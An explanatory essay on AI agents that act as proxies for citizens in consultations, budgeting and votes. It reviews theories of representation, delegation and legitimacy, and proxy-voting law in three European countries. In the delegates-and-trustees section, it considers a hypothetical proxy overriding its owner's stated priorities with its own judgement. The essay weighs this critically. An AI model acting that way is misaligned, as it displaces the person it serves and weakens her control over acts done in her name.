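# AI Proxies in Civic Decisions: Legitimacy, Consent, Audit, Revocation and Accountability

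## What an AI proxy does and how its legitimacy is judged

An AI proxy is a software agent that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of an identified person. It might send that person's opinion to a public consultation, argue for it in a discussion, or cast a vote. The person it acts for is called the represented person, or the principal in agency law. The mandate is what that person has authorised: which decisions, which acts, for how long and with what instructions. Current proxies run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can read, write and act on instructions.

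Working proxies are very new, though the idea is about twenty years older. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate for their users. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of agents that spoke for 746 people in dividing a budget.

### The shortage of time

Most people have no part in most of the decisions that affect them. Low and Duys give two examples in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 essay: a tenant committee rules on a rent increase, or an online community rewrites its rules, and the people affected find out afterwards. Groups usually send one person to speak for many. That works at almost any scale, but it leaves what Low and colleagues call a legitimacy gap, because somebody else now decides for people who used to decide themselves.

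Few people took part when governments tried online voting, an obvious alternative to AI proxies, according to two examples in *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo's answers to common questions about his own proposal. Madrid residents could use Decide Madrid to direct some 30 million euros of public investment in a single round, but he reports that only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual, which asks the public simple questions about senate bills, was getting only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade. Hidalgo concludes that people are short of time and "cognitive bandwidth", the number of different things they can attend to, and that another voting website would not fix either shortage.

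That is a plausible reading of the numbers, but they would look much the same if people stayed away because they expected participating to change nothing. Apathy is a weaker explanation, because Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research that found more people willing to deliberate than is commonly assumed.

Absence also skews results. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) models groups that vote repeatedly under rules meant to spread wins fairly over time. When some voters were absent, influence became more unequal and voters had longer losing streaks. Agents voting in place of the absentees mostly restored fairness to the level expected with full turnout. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which discusses the work in the context of city budgets, such agents learn from participants' voting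 behaviour. They therefore presumably do least for someone who has never voted.

### Where the idea came from

Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005), in *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, proposed software agents for tasks such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate. They mainly wanted to make such applications easier to write and adapt. Hilbert (2007), in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, imagined a "deliberationware democracy", in which software agents feed every citizen's opinions into one digital system that works out the common will. These agents serve the system more than they serve any one citizen, and Hilbert meant the scheme to do away with representation altogether.

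César Hidalgo presented the personal version, which he named augmented democracy, in a TED2018 talk recorded on the MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy* page. Each citizen would have a "digital twin", a program that combines data about the user (survey answers, reading habits, purchases, the user's corrections of its earlier mistakes) with information about a bill to predict how the user would vote. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding experiments, partly because he thought the software of the day was not good enough.

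Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) gives two reasons in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. The models work directly in ordinary language, the form that policy proposals and people's opinions take, and many suppliers compete to offer them, so a citizen who distrusts one can switch to another. He places augmented democracy between representative and direct democracy. Voters now choose among parties, each with its bundle of policies. If software did the reading for them, they could take a position on each policy separately.

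The best-known recent version is AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from *Rewiring Democracy* by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They begin with an assistant that advises on candidates and ballot questions, then describe one that votes, and end with a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and pass laws. They acknowledge that the later stages are speculative.

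### A resident and a city budget

City budgeting is a more modest case. Frederick (2026), in *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*, counts more than 7,000 cities where residents choose how to spend part of the public money. Suppose one of these cities asks residents to divide 100 points among street lighting, a playground, longer library hours and bus shelters, and a nurse who works nights wants a say but cannot come to the meetings.

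Her proxy starts by interviewing her. She tells it that the road by her daughter's school is too dark, that she likes the library, and that she has no view on bus shelters. The software stores this in its memory. It then reads the city's descriptions of the projects and uses that memory to write a short opinion and divide points among the projects, say 50 for lighting, 30 for the library and 10 for each of the others. Other residents and their proxies put forward compromise plans. Her proxy ranks these plans by how well they fit what she said, and may propose one of its own. Some days later she reviews what it did, finds that it gave up library hours too readily, and corrects the opinion or the memory behind it.

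This is roughly the sequence that Low and colleagues built, applied in a city hall. On their platform, a change to the agent's memory alters what it does in every later discussion, while a change to one opinion does not carry over. The nurse would need to know which of the two she was editing. She would also have to watch the interview because, as Low and Duys warn, the choice of questions steers the answers. If the software had started with her daughter's reading, the library might have come first.

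### Degrees of delegation

The nurse could hand over much less than this, or more. The software can do the following, listed in order of how far it takes part in the decision.

1. It advises. It tells her that the consultation is open, explains the projects and points out which ones bear on things she cares about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that even bare notices of relevant lawmaking would bring substantial benefits to democratic engagement.
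2. It drafts. It writes her comment or fills in the points, and she reads the result, changes it and sends it herself.
3. It submits. Under a standing instruction, it sends comments that she may not have read.
4. It deliberates. It answers other people's arguments, proposes compromises and ranks them, and the position it defends can shift along the way.
5. It casts a vote, which goes straight into the count.

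Strictly speaking, software becomes a citizen's proxy only when it submits something for her, putting words she may never have seen on record as hers. Before that, she performs every public act herself, and the software is a more capable version of the websites that match voters to candidates.

Voting comes last because a vote counts directly, but an agent that votes does not necessarily have the most freedom. An instruction such as "yes on the lighting bond" leaves it nothing to decide. An agent that deliberates has to decide far more on its own, because nobody can write instructions for every argument that might come up in a debate.

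Proxies also differ in how often they check back with their owners. In the AI Frontiers excerpt, Schneier and Sanders describe a proxy that acts alone where its owner's past behaviour makes her position clear, asks when it is unsure, and consults her as often as she likes. Habermolt lets users set a schedule on which their agents join new discussions, and users need not know about most of these discussions. In this respect, the nurse delegates less when she approves a vote on her phone than when her proxy posts a comment while she sleeps.

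### What an AI proxy is not

Much of what people call AI in democracy involves no proxy. An AI mediator works on what humans have already said. The Habermas Machine drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms, and Pol.is maps agreement and disagreement from their votes on one another's comments. These tools can process thousands of contributions, but people still have to write each one and come back as the discussion develops. Nearly all current government use of AI supports participation in this way. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) reports on a joint study with the OECD that sorted 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses. These include translation, chatbots, moderation and comment analysis, but not personal representation.

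A simulated public is a set of artificial respondents that researchers or companies question in place of real people. Start-ups such as Simile and Aaru build them to predict how populations will behave. The technology can be identical to a proxy's, and the predictions may be good, but the people behind the data have not authorised anyone to speak for them and cannot correct what the simulation attributes to them. Low and Duys accept that knowing what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate. They class Hidalgo's augmented democracy as a simulation, which seems unfair because users could correct their twins and withdraw their data at any moment. The stand-ins for absent voters in the 2025 voting model are harder to classify. They act for particular people, and whether they count as proxies depends on whether those people agreed.

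A single "AI politician" is a different case. Hidalgo's example is Sam, a virtual politician in New Zealand designed to learn the preferences of New Zealanders in general. Sam represents a collective, so no individual New Zealander can instruct or dismiss it.

Outside observers may be unable to tell a crowd of proxies from a crowd of bots. Voinea (2026), in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, warns that human-like agents running without continuous human control can fabricate majorities. The definition includes the words "identified person" to distinguish proxies from bots, but this only helps if someone can check that the person is real and sent the agent.

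### Where a proxy might act

Public elections carry the highest stakes because they decide who holds power, and voters generally cannot reverse a mistake until the next election. Ballot measures ask voters to decide on a specific text, usually by voting yes or no. Schneier and Sanders see the most room for proxies in ballot measures, since good software might help a voter handle hundreds of questions, while a paper voting guide is practical for only a handful.

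In a public consultation, officials collect residents' views but make the decision themselves. *QC gov't gives residents formal role in city budget process* (Baclig, 2026) describes an ordinance of this type in Quezon City, Philippines, which gives residents and accredited civic groups a formal chance to comment on spending priorities. In Albuquerque, residents vote for the projects that will get money. "Participatory budgeting" can refer to both arrangements, but a proxy's mistake matters more in the second because each vote helps decide which projects are funded.

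Deliberative forums, such as citizens' assemblies, bring together a few dozen people to study a question and make recommendations, which are usually not binding. A forum's value lies in the reasoning of the people in the room, so sending an AI proxy gives up more than the low legal stakes suggest.

Associations and companies set many of their own voting rules. This category includes the tenant committee, the online community, shareholder votes, and company feedback sessions on new products. Hidalgo and the AI Frontiers excerpt both predict that personal agents will catch on in private life before they reach government.

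### Judging the result

Legitimacy gives people who lose a decision reason to accept it as rightly made. If a city chooses street lights over a playground, for example, the parent who wanted the playground needs such a reason.

Political scientists commonly look for that reason in three places. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, explains them by extending Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people and from a government that responds to it. Output legitimacy comes from results that work for the people. Fritz Scharpf developed this pair from David Easton's theory of political systems. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output, carried out with the people. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput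 legitimacy*, judge that procedure by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

Scholars often accept that good results can make up for limited participation, or wide participation for poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that good procedure cannot make up for limited participation or poor results, although bad procedure can cast doubt on both participation and results.

A city could run its agents on secure servers, treat them all equally and publish every rule, and still have no more input from residents than before if the opinions came from the language model, however many submissions it received. Even so, procedure matters more with proxies than with a show of hands, because software does so much between a resident forming an opinion and the city counting it. The criteria can also conflict, as Schmidt and Wood acknowledge. For example, opening the nurse's proxy to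 inspection may also expose her political views.

Accountability, the first of their criteria for procedure, needs a more precise meaning than it has in speeches. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is owed the account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be informal, like a ruined reputation, and need not follow in a given case, but they must be possible. Bovens also insists that accountability looks backwards, so it means answering to the nurse for what the agent did, while asking her for instructions beforehand is consultation.

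Publishing a record of everything her proxy did would therefore not be enough. Such transparency gives a forum information but obliges nobody to answer. If the proxy bargained away her library hours, someone would have to explain why, to her or to a body such as a court or the city's auditor. Depending on the answer, they would have to risk losing something, such as a contract or the right to connect agents to the consultation. For Bovens, the actor is always an individual or an organisation, and the proxy is neither. It can print an explanation on request, but a fine or a dismissal has no effect on it, so the actor has to be the company that runs it, the city that let it in, or the nurse herself.

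## Whether a citizen's voice can be handed to a machine

Someone can be held accountable for what a proxy does without the proxy representing anyone. A court could fine a company for sending a city a thousand invented opinions, but they would still be nobody's opinions. For the nurse's proxy to represent her, there must be some further connection between them, and political theorists disagree about what that connection is.

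### What makes something a representative

Most of them start from Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives her simplest definition, that to represent people is to make them "present again". Much of her analysis concerns authorisation (how the representative got the position), accountability (whether the represented can punish the representative, or at least get a response) and acting for someone (the work of representing).

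A proxy can meet the authorisation condition, perhaps better than a politician can. The nurse chooses and instructs her agent, but she may have voted against her city councillor. She must, however, know what she is handing over. Wendy Salkin, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, describes authorisation as a conscious grant of discretionary power, so a default setting that nobody noticed would not count.

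Accountability is harder to secure. Pitkin had in mind mechanisms such as voting a representative out, which work because politicians want to keep their seats, and software has no seat to lose. Sanctions often fail with human representatives too, so Jane Mansbridge, another theorist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that voters put their effort into choosing someone who already wants what they want. Accountability then mostly means explanation and conversation, though dismissal remains possible. This fits a proxy quite well, since the nurse can question it at any hour for as long as she likes. But Mansbridge's model works only if the agent has its own reasons for doing what the principal wants, and the nurse cannot look inside a language model to check. She has only its record and its explanations, and a fluent explanation written after a vote may not describe what produced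 the vote.

For Pitkin, acting for someone means promoting her interest in a way that responds to her wishes. The representative must act with some independence, and the represented person must also be capable of action and judgement, so that she is in some sense acting through the representative. A program that only transmits "yes on the lighting bond" therefore represents nobody. A proxy that trades library hours for a better lighting plan acts independently enough to qualify, provided the nurse would not object. Pitkin wrote that a represented person's wishes need not be active, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The ten points for bus shelters fit this test poorly, because the nurse said she had no view and the number did not come from her.

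For civic purposes, it may be enough that a proxy's actions depend on the citizen's wishes and on the facts, as a good representative's decisions would. Anyone who believes that judgement requires a mind will still say that software can never exercise it, however good the software gets.

### Accepted by whom

Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 general theory of representation requires much less. A representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. If the city clerk counts the proxy's points as the nurse's, the proxy represents her, even if she never sent it. The theory describes who is a representative and leaves open whether they should be, so it also covers a dictator's ambassador. Under this theory, whoever decides which submissions the consultation software accepts also decides who represents whom.

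Salkin describes how informal spokespeople gain standing when audiences treat them as credible sources on what a group wants, or invite them to represent it. She insists that neither amounts to authorisation. A planning office that questioned simulated residents and reported the answers as the neighbourhood's view would give the simulations standing in much the same way.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) examines the claim that underlies a representative's position. Someone (the maker) tells an audience that a representative (the subject) stands for a certain picture of the represented (the object), which relates to actual people (the referent). In the budget case, the nurse or the company puts forward the proxy as standing for a safety-minded parent who likes libraries. The nurse is the referent, and the city is the audience. Saward criticizes Pitkin for treating the represented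 as already known, as if a representative only had to pass on information about them. With a proxy, the gap between picture and person is unusually literal, because the agent acts on a stored memory, which is a short text about the nurse.

Any such claim can be disputed, above all by the people it describes, who can always reply "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward calls this reading back. His *Making Representations* ties a measure of democratic legitimacy to acceptance by the appropriate constituency under certain conditions. A proxy's constituency is one person, so acceptance should be easy to get, but she cannot dispute a claim she has not seen. On Habermolt, an agent may join discussions its user never hears about. Saward also warns that claims to speak for people can silence them. For example, officials who already have an opinion on file under the nurse's name have less reason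 to call her.

Even the nurse's acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains that if politicians shape their voters' preferences, those preferences cannot serve as an independent standard for judging the politicians. Similarly, if the proxy's own interview led the nurse to put lighting first, her later report that the proxy captured her view perfectly is little evidence that it represented her well.

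### The case for delegating

None of these accounts rules out delegation, and Green-Armytage (2014) argues in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* that democracy requires it. The argument rests on two axioms: citizens ought to have a right to vote on collective decisions, and a right to delegate their votes to others, and take them back, as they see fit. It follows that voluntary delegation is more democratic than both an ordinary parliament, where citizens cannot vote directly, and a direct democracy that forbids delegation.

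The right to delegate is the axiom that needs defending. Green-Armytage argues that it preserves the voting power of people who have no time to vote or no time to study the question. He adds that delegation can transfer information rather than power, if the voter copies a better-informed person's vote onto her own ballot and casts it herself. Forbidding this would restrict what she may learn from others.

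Since the nineteenth century, reformers have proposed letting people delegate their votes to any other voter. Academic work on the idea sped up in the late 1960s, as people began to realise how much computers might change. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, proposed that voters approve all legislation directly or through a proxy. They would vote from a console at home, delegate every issue or only some, and change proxies at will, so a representative's voting power might vary from day to day. Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that politics might then move too fast for people who think about public questions but belong to no elite to influence those who vote without much thought. He wanted every referendum held twice, at least six weeks apart.

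The best-known modern version of the idea is liquid democracy. *Liquid Democracy* (Blum and Zuber, 2016) describes it as direct participation combined with highly flexible representation. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* quotes Blum and Zuber's four defining features: direct democracy, flexible delegation, meta-delegation (a delegate may pass votes on) and instant recall. Free choice of delegate and instant recall serve the purpose that elections serve in other systems. A voter who had to choose from a short official list would be in much the same position as one choosing among party candidates, and one who had to wait four years to withdraw her vote would have no more control over her delegate than she has over a member of parliament. A city that admitted AI proxies from only one supplier would breach the condition of free choice, even if every resident could switch their proxy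 off.

Green-Armytage also models why delegation should improve decisions. Each person has a true position on an issue, the one she would vote for if fully informed, and a hurried vote misses it by some amount. Her loss is the squared distance between the vote cast and her true position. She can vote herself or delegate to someone better informed whose values she can only estimate. If her own vote would miss by 3 points, a loss of 9, and the delegate's would miss by 2, a loss of 4, she should delegate. Since she delegates only when it lowers her expected loss, having the option cannot make her worse off.

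This depends on Green-Armytage's stated assumption that voters know how well informed they are and how well they know their delegates. If the nurse thinks her proxy misses by 2 when it misses by 5, delegating raises her loss from 9 to 25. Shared errors are a separate problem. The group's decision in his model is the median vote, and individual mistakes in opposite directions tend to leave the median where it was. But if thousands of proxies run on one language model with a political lean, that lean shifts the median.

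In the AI Frontiers excerpt, Schneier and Sanders extend the case for delegation to software. People in a persistent minority may have no representative who shares their views, and poorer people often vote less. Equal access to personal proxies might ease both problems. Schneier and Sanders would also have AI speak for children, animals and future generations. Delegation cannot justify that, because an animal or an unborn person cannot appoint an agent or recall it.

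Their more interesting argument, from precedent, is that everyone in a complex society already cedes the most important decisions to "a faceless machine", meaning its institutions. Few parents, for example, have time to read the books their children's schools assign. This is true, but they also say people put up with it because most want to believe they can step in by voting officials out, passing a ballot measure or picketing the building. The vote is therefore one of the controls on other kinds of delegation. If a proxy casts the vote too, the person is left with the power to overrule or dismiss the proxy, so their whole case depends on whether she can use that power in practice.

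Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, is less hopeful about the long, frequent ballots that Schneier and Sanders imagine. He expects AI to make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more common, by drafting laws and organising support, but also to erode the deliberation that gives their results legitimacy. Shubik had much the same worry when computers were slower.

### Delegates and trustees

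A representative who disagrees with the people he represents can act as a delegate, following their expressed wishes, or as a trustee, following his own view of what is best. Scholars associate the delegate position with James Madison. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". According to Pitkin, Burke thought that interests were objective and existed independently of any particular person. If so, an able representative might see the voters' interest better than they did.

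Suppose the nurse's proxy reads the city's accident records. The dark road by the school has had no injuries in ten years, but drivers have hit three children at an exposed bus stop nearby. If the proxy acts as a delegate, it gives lighting its 50 points, but if it acts as a trustee, it moves most of them to bus shelters, which she told it she had no view on.

Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the old distinction between delegates and trustees conflates three things: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how responsive it is to sanctions. A proxy that moves the points still aims at her daughter's safety, as she asked, and uses its own judgement only about the means. A proxy that aimed at the good of the whole city would depart further from her wishes, even if it deferred to her on every question of fact.

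The choice between delegate and trustee matters more for software than for a politician because software can have so much more information than the person it represents. A proxy that has read every budget document will have grounds to overrule a busy citizen on almost any question, so letting it act as a trustee could leave her instructions with hardly any effect. She would also struggle to tell whether an unexpected vote reflected better information or a malfunction. Burke sat in an assembly whose other members used their own judgement. If one model serves half the city, all those citizens have the same trustee, and its judgement of what is good for them comes from a company's training process.

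But the practical excuse for trusteeship is weaker for a proxy than for a member of parliament, who cannot ask every constituent about every amendment. A proxy has one principal and can send her the accident figures in a message. This returns some of the work she wanted to avoid, but only when the proxy would otherwise go against her. Pitkin's condition that the represented person not object points to the same arrangement, in which the proxy judges the means but asks before contradicting a stated wish.

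Some people will want to give it more freedom than that. A 2017 study by Claudia Landwehr and Nils Steiner, described in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, found four understandings of democracy among German citizens. One favours shielding decisions from electoral pressure and trusting representatives to serve people's interests. Blum and Zuber pair liquid democracy with a trustee model. A trustee is defensible if the citizen knowingly chose it and can dismiss it at any time, but much harder to defend if a supplier set it as the default. Experiments are needed to establish whether language models reliably keep to either role.

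### Views that people form by taking part

Everything so far takes the nurse's views as given. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that public duties educate the people who perform them, and Carole Pateman applied the argument to workplaces in 1970. Schneier and Sanders trace the idea to Aristotle and call it the most basic concern about their own proposal. People form political views partly by arguing with others, and someone who sends a proxy misses those arguments. The decision therefore rests on less considered views, and over the years the citizen gets worse at forming them.

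Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to systems that predict votes from survey answers. Such systems treat a person's preferences as fixed, which designers could partly correct by consulting her several times. Lazar and Manuali think it is a more serious fault that the systems give her no chance to change her mind by engaging with someone who disagrees. They value that engagement for its own sake, and because it makes compromise easier. Agents that deliberate do not solve this problem. An agent on Habermolt can revise the written position it defends, but its owner's view does not change unless she reads the deliberation and reconsiders.

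Without a proxy, the nurse would have missed the meeting and learned nothing from it. If she reads why her proxy gave up library hours, she at least meets an argument she would otherwise have missed, though it would take trials to learn how often that changes anyone's mind. The case is different for a neighbour who has gone to meetings for years and now sends an agent. He gets out of practice, which he may accept for himself, but the other people at the meeting also lose the benefit of arguing with him, and he cannot waive that on their behalf.

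Drawing on Jürgen Habermas and others, Lazar and Manuali distinguish the informal public sphere, where people talk without having to decide anything, from the formal one, where officials deliberate and act. Defenders of proxies could use this distinction to argue that citizens might form their views by talking to each other and then let an agent carry the results to city hall. Lazar and Manuali instead want language models to help people find information and talk to each other, and to be kept well away from official decisions. They also distrust encouraging results from experiments close to Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which people calmly discuss matters that barely affect them, unlike residents arguing over whose street gets the lights.

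Lazar and Manuali also doubt the quality of the decisions. One classic argument for democracy is the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but if they all copied one model with the same accuracy, the majority would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Real proxies would fall somewhere between, since each also works from its owner's memory, but they may not be as varied as the people they represent.

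### Responsibility and the shared moment of voting

Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) treats citizens as sharing responsibility for what their state does. On a view like this, a vote is one person's part in a joint act, and it seems wrong to pass that part to software, which cannot bear responsibility for anything. The premise is sound, but it does not rule out delegation. Someone who appoints a human proxy remains responsible for choosing and supervising him, and the same can hold for software, though a citizen who delegates to software has nobody to share the blame with. The argument does condemn careless delegation. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), which proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on all legislation, concedes that people may answer on a whim when they are asked only for their opinion and bear no responsibility for the consequences.

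Chapman, in *The Distinctive Value of Elections and the Case for Compulsory Voting* (2019), has a different reason for wanting people to vote themselves. Government usually runs on delegation, but in an election, ideally, nearly everyone votes on the same day and each vote counts equally. Knowing that an election is coming gives people a reason to follow politics, and American Google searches for the word "politics" peak in the October before a presidential election. Campaigners find an audience, people with little influence can count on others like them to vote, and losers find it harder to believe that they speak for a silent majority. Democracy Paradox's *Emilee Booth Chapman Has Ideas About Voting with Profound Implications* (2022) quotes her later book, in which she writes that the democratic value of elections "depends on how citizens perceive and experience electoral moments".

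If everyone voted by proxy, officials would still face the whole electorate, and the count would still disprove claims about silent majorities. But voters would have much less reason to pay attention before an election, and an exchange of data between servers would replace a public act that citizens perform as equals. Continuous polling through proxies, which Schneier and Sanders also suggest, would eliminate the election as a shared event altogether.

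Chapman limits her argument to elections, and possibly referendums, in large societies. She thinks the special virtues of elections may matter less in small communities that give everyone steady and equal ways to take part, so her argument has little force against a proxy in a well-run tenant committee.

She also has a test for inaction that suits standing mandates. Staying out of politics counts as passive participation only if people believe they could step in, and that it would be proper to do so, when they dislike where things are going. By that standard, a vote the proxy casts while the nurse sleeps is still hers if she knows such votes happen and thinks she could stop one, but not if she has forgotten the proxy exists.

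Defenders of proxies can answer that the shared moment is already only partly shared, since many people never vote and nonvoters are more often poor. Chapman accepts these facts and concludes that the law should require people to turn out. The research she reviews offers only modest support for proxies. Compulsory voting often raises turnout by 15 percentage points or more, while uncontroversial reforms that make voting more convenient add a few points at best and typically bring in few new voters from underrepresented groups. A proxy saves more effort than a nearer polling station because it also does the reading, so it might do better, but it will do little for people who stay away because they think nobody in power listens.

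Higher turnout also has less democratic value than it seems to. The Blog of the APA's *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* (2025) argues, against Chapman's side, that high turnout has democratic value only when it expresses free participation that responds to reasons. A proxy might meet that standard if it votes on a mandate that its owner thought about. If a state gave every registered voter a proxy that was switched on by default, turnout would reach 100 percent but have almost no democratic value.

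### Why accurate prediction is not participation

Lazar and Manuali ask what would be missing even if proxies worked well. They list six things that make democracy valuable. Equality, authorisation and participation matter in themselves, while the other three matter for their effects. Conciliation helps rivals live with the result, transformation leads people to revise their views, and collective intelligence produces better decisions. A proxy that predicted every vote perfectly would leave the totals unchanged but still remove participation, because participation requires people to act themselves. Suzanne Dovi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides presence in politics into attendance, voice and voting. A proxy can supply the voice and the vote, but not the attendance.

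Lazar and Manuali also argue from the position of the losing side. They say procedures for settling conflicts need to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote with protection for minorities and basic rights meets that standard, but a language model does not, because nobody can inspect how it got from thousands of inputs to one result or rule out that someone steered it. This argument is convincing against a model that writes the group's decision. They also apply it to proxies, but it is weaker there, because a city can count proxies' votes by simple majority, and nobody inspects how human voters make up their minds either. Losers may fairly doubt, however, whether the votes belong to the people named on them. If 6,000 of 10,000 votes came through one company's product, the parent who wanted the playground is entitled to ask what that product does to votes.

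The procedural argument identifies a real loss, but how much that loss should count depends on what the proxy replaces. Elected politicians also make decisions without citizens taking part, and often represent them badly. Lazar and Manuali grant that a proxy could be more faithful than a politician and that the experiment is worth running, but they conclude that it is a bad idea on first principles. The neighbour who already votes and argues would give up participation for very little in return. The nurse has less to give up, and she gains some of the equality and control that she is supposed to have now but doesn't.

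### Votes, drafts and advice

Most of these objections weaken as the software does less. The worries about responsibility and the shared moment of voting apply to software that casts a vote but hardly to software that advises, because an advised voter still decides, turns up and answers for her choice. The losers' complaint about opacity also applies mainly to software whose output enters the count or the bargaining before it. It hardly applies to Green-Armytage's voter, who copies a recommendation onto her own ballot. It does apply to an agent that deliberates for her, even if it never votes, because the agent makes concessions in her name and takes her place in the exchange that was supposed to change her mind.

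The objection about how people form their views applies even to advice, because an adviser chooses what to bring up. Lazar and Manuali cite research showing that language models have political biases and that their summaries tend to keep common points and omit rare but important ones. They still think well-tested models could help people navigate public information. An adviser that shows its sources may also leave a citizen better able to argue. Schneier and Sanders warn that people who start to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose any conviction of their own.

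Drafting may carry more of this risk than advice, because people work out what they think partly by writing. If the nurse opens her phone after a shift and finds a finished paragraph about street lighting, she can approve it in two seconds, and the city will receive an opinion she endorsed but never quite formed. Software that asked her three questions and let her write the paragraph herself would avoid much of this, but she may not have the ten minutes it would take.

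## Who may lawfully vote or speak for someone else

The nurse could ask her sister to write that paragraph for her, and the city would have no reason to object, but in most countries it would be illegal for her sister to vote in her place. Under election law, it matters who performs the act. The rules for public comment mostly didn't specify who had to do it until California tightened its own in September 2026.

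### Human proxies in three countries

The United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands each let a voter appoint another voter to cast her ballot.

In the UK, a voter needs a reason to appoint a proxy. The government's guidance, *Voting by proxy*, gives examples such as being away on polling day, living overseas, having a medical issue or disability, and work or military service. The voter must normally apply by 5pm six working days before the election, or 14 working days before in Northern Ireland. In England, Scotland and Wales, an emergency such as an accident or a lost photo ID extends the deadline to 5pm on polling day. If the emergency is medical or work-related, someone such as a doctor or employer must sign the form.

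The voter's proxy must be a registered voter with the right to vote in that type of election. For Northern Ireland, the *Elections Act 2022* states that anyone not on a parliamentary register is "not capable" of voting as a proxy. Under *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, a companion page to the guidance, one person can act for two others, or for four if at least two of them registered from abroad. The *Elections Act 2022* also makes it an offence to appoint someone knowing that they have already reached the limit.

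In France, a voter can appoint a proxy without giving a reason. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Instruction relative au vote par procuration* (2026), a guide for mayors and police, sets out the procedure. The voter fills in a form or an online request, then usually proves her identity in person at a police station, court or consulate. According to Service-Public's *You can now apply for a 100% proxy online* (2025), since November 2025 she can do everything online for any election if she has a certified digital identity. She must visit a town hall or consulate to get that certification.

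The national electoral register then checks that both people are on the rolls and that the proxy is within the limit. A French voter can normally hold two proxies, at most one of them made in France. If someone is given too many, only the earliest registered ones are valid. On election day the proxy shows his own identity card, takes an envelope into the booth, puts it in the box and signs the roll beside the absent voter's name.

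The Dutch procedure is the most informal. Gemeente Nijkerk's *Stemmen met volmacht* (2026), a municipal notice, lets a voter and a proxy fill in and sign the back of a polling card and hand over a copy of the voter's identity document, which can be a photo on a phone. The voter can also request a written version from the municipality. Either way, the proxy must cast the extra vote together with their own. VGN's *Stemmen bij volmacht* (2026), guidance from the Dutch association of disability care providers, gave the limit as two proxy votes per person in March 2026.

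Dutch law also requires the request for a proxy to come from the absent voter. According to Gemeente Wormerland's *Iemand machtigen om voor u te stemmen bij verkiezingen*, anyone who offers to vote for somebody else commits a crime. A company that advertised a voting agent to the public would be making much the same offer to everyone at once.

An AI agent cannot lawfully be a proxy in any of the three countries, because it can never be on an electoral roll. The caps on how many proxies one person may hold would also exclude it, since a product with 10,000 users would hold 10,000 proxies. But a human proxy can take advice from software. If the nurse appointed her sister, who then voted as an app recommended, nobody at the polling station could tell.

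Nobody could tell if her sister ignored her wishes, either. The British guidance tells voters to choose someone they trust and to tell that person which candidate to vote for. The human proxy is supposed to act as a delegate and follow those instructions, but alone in the booth he can use his own judgment, as a trustee would.

### Why most countries refuse

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives citizens two rights that bear on delegation. They may take part in public affairs "directly or through freely chosen representatives", and they may vote in elections with equal suffrage and a secret ballot that guarantee the free expression of their will. The treaty does not forbid proxy voting, but proxy voting strains each of those guarantees. The proxy knows how the absent voter meant to vote, one person casts two or three ballots,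 and a domineering relative can pressure a voter into handing over her vote.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, accepts proxy voting in its 2002 Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters only under very strict rules, including a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold. The code also requires voting to be individual and requires states to prohibit any control by one voter over another's vote. In a written answer that the Assemblée nationale published after the 2005 referendum, the French government similarly said that the law has to confine proxy voting because it departs from the constitutional principle of a secret and personal vote.

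After the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, members of parliament questioned the interior minister, Heerma (2026), about suspected fraud in Gorinchem. Proxies accounted for roughly a fifth of the votes at one polling station (about 135 of 650), and there were signs that someone had prepared several of them in a similar way. Proxies can reach this share even with a cap of two per person. A high share does not prove fraud, since a polling station near a care home might also have one.

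In a debate recorded on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2026), one speaker called proxy voting the greatest legal form of influence on votes, because the absent voter never learns whether her proxy voted as she wished. An amendment published on 1848, a website with Dutch parliamentary papers, would cut the number of proxy votes a person may cast from two to one for much the same reason. In a letter on the same site, the minister said the amendment was meant to make it harder to collect and concentrate votes.

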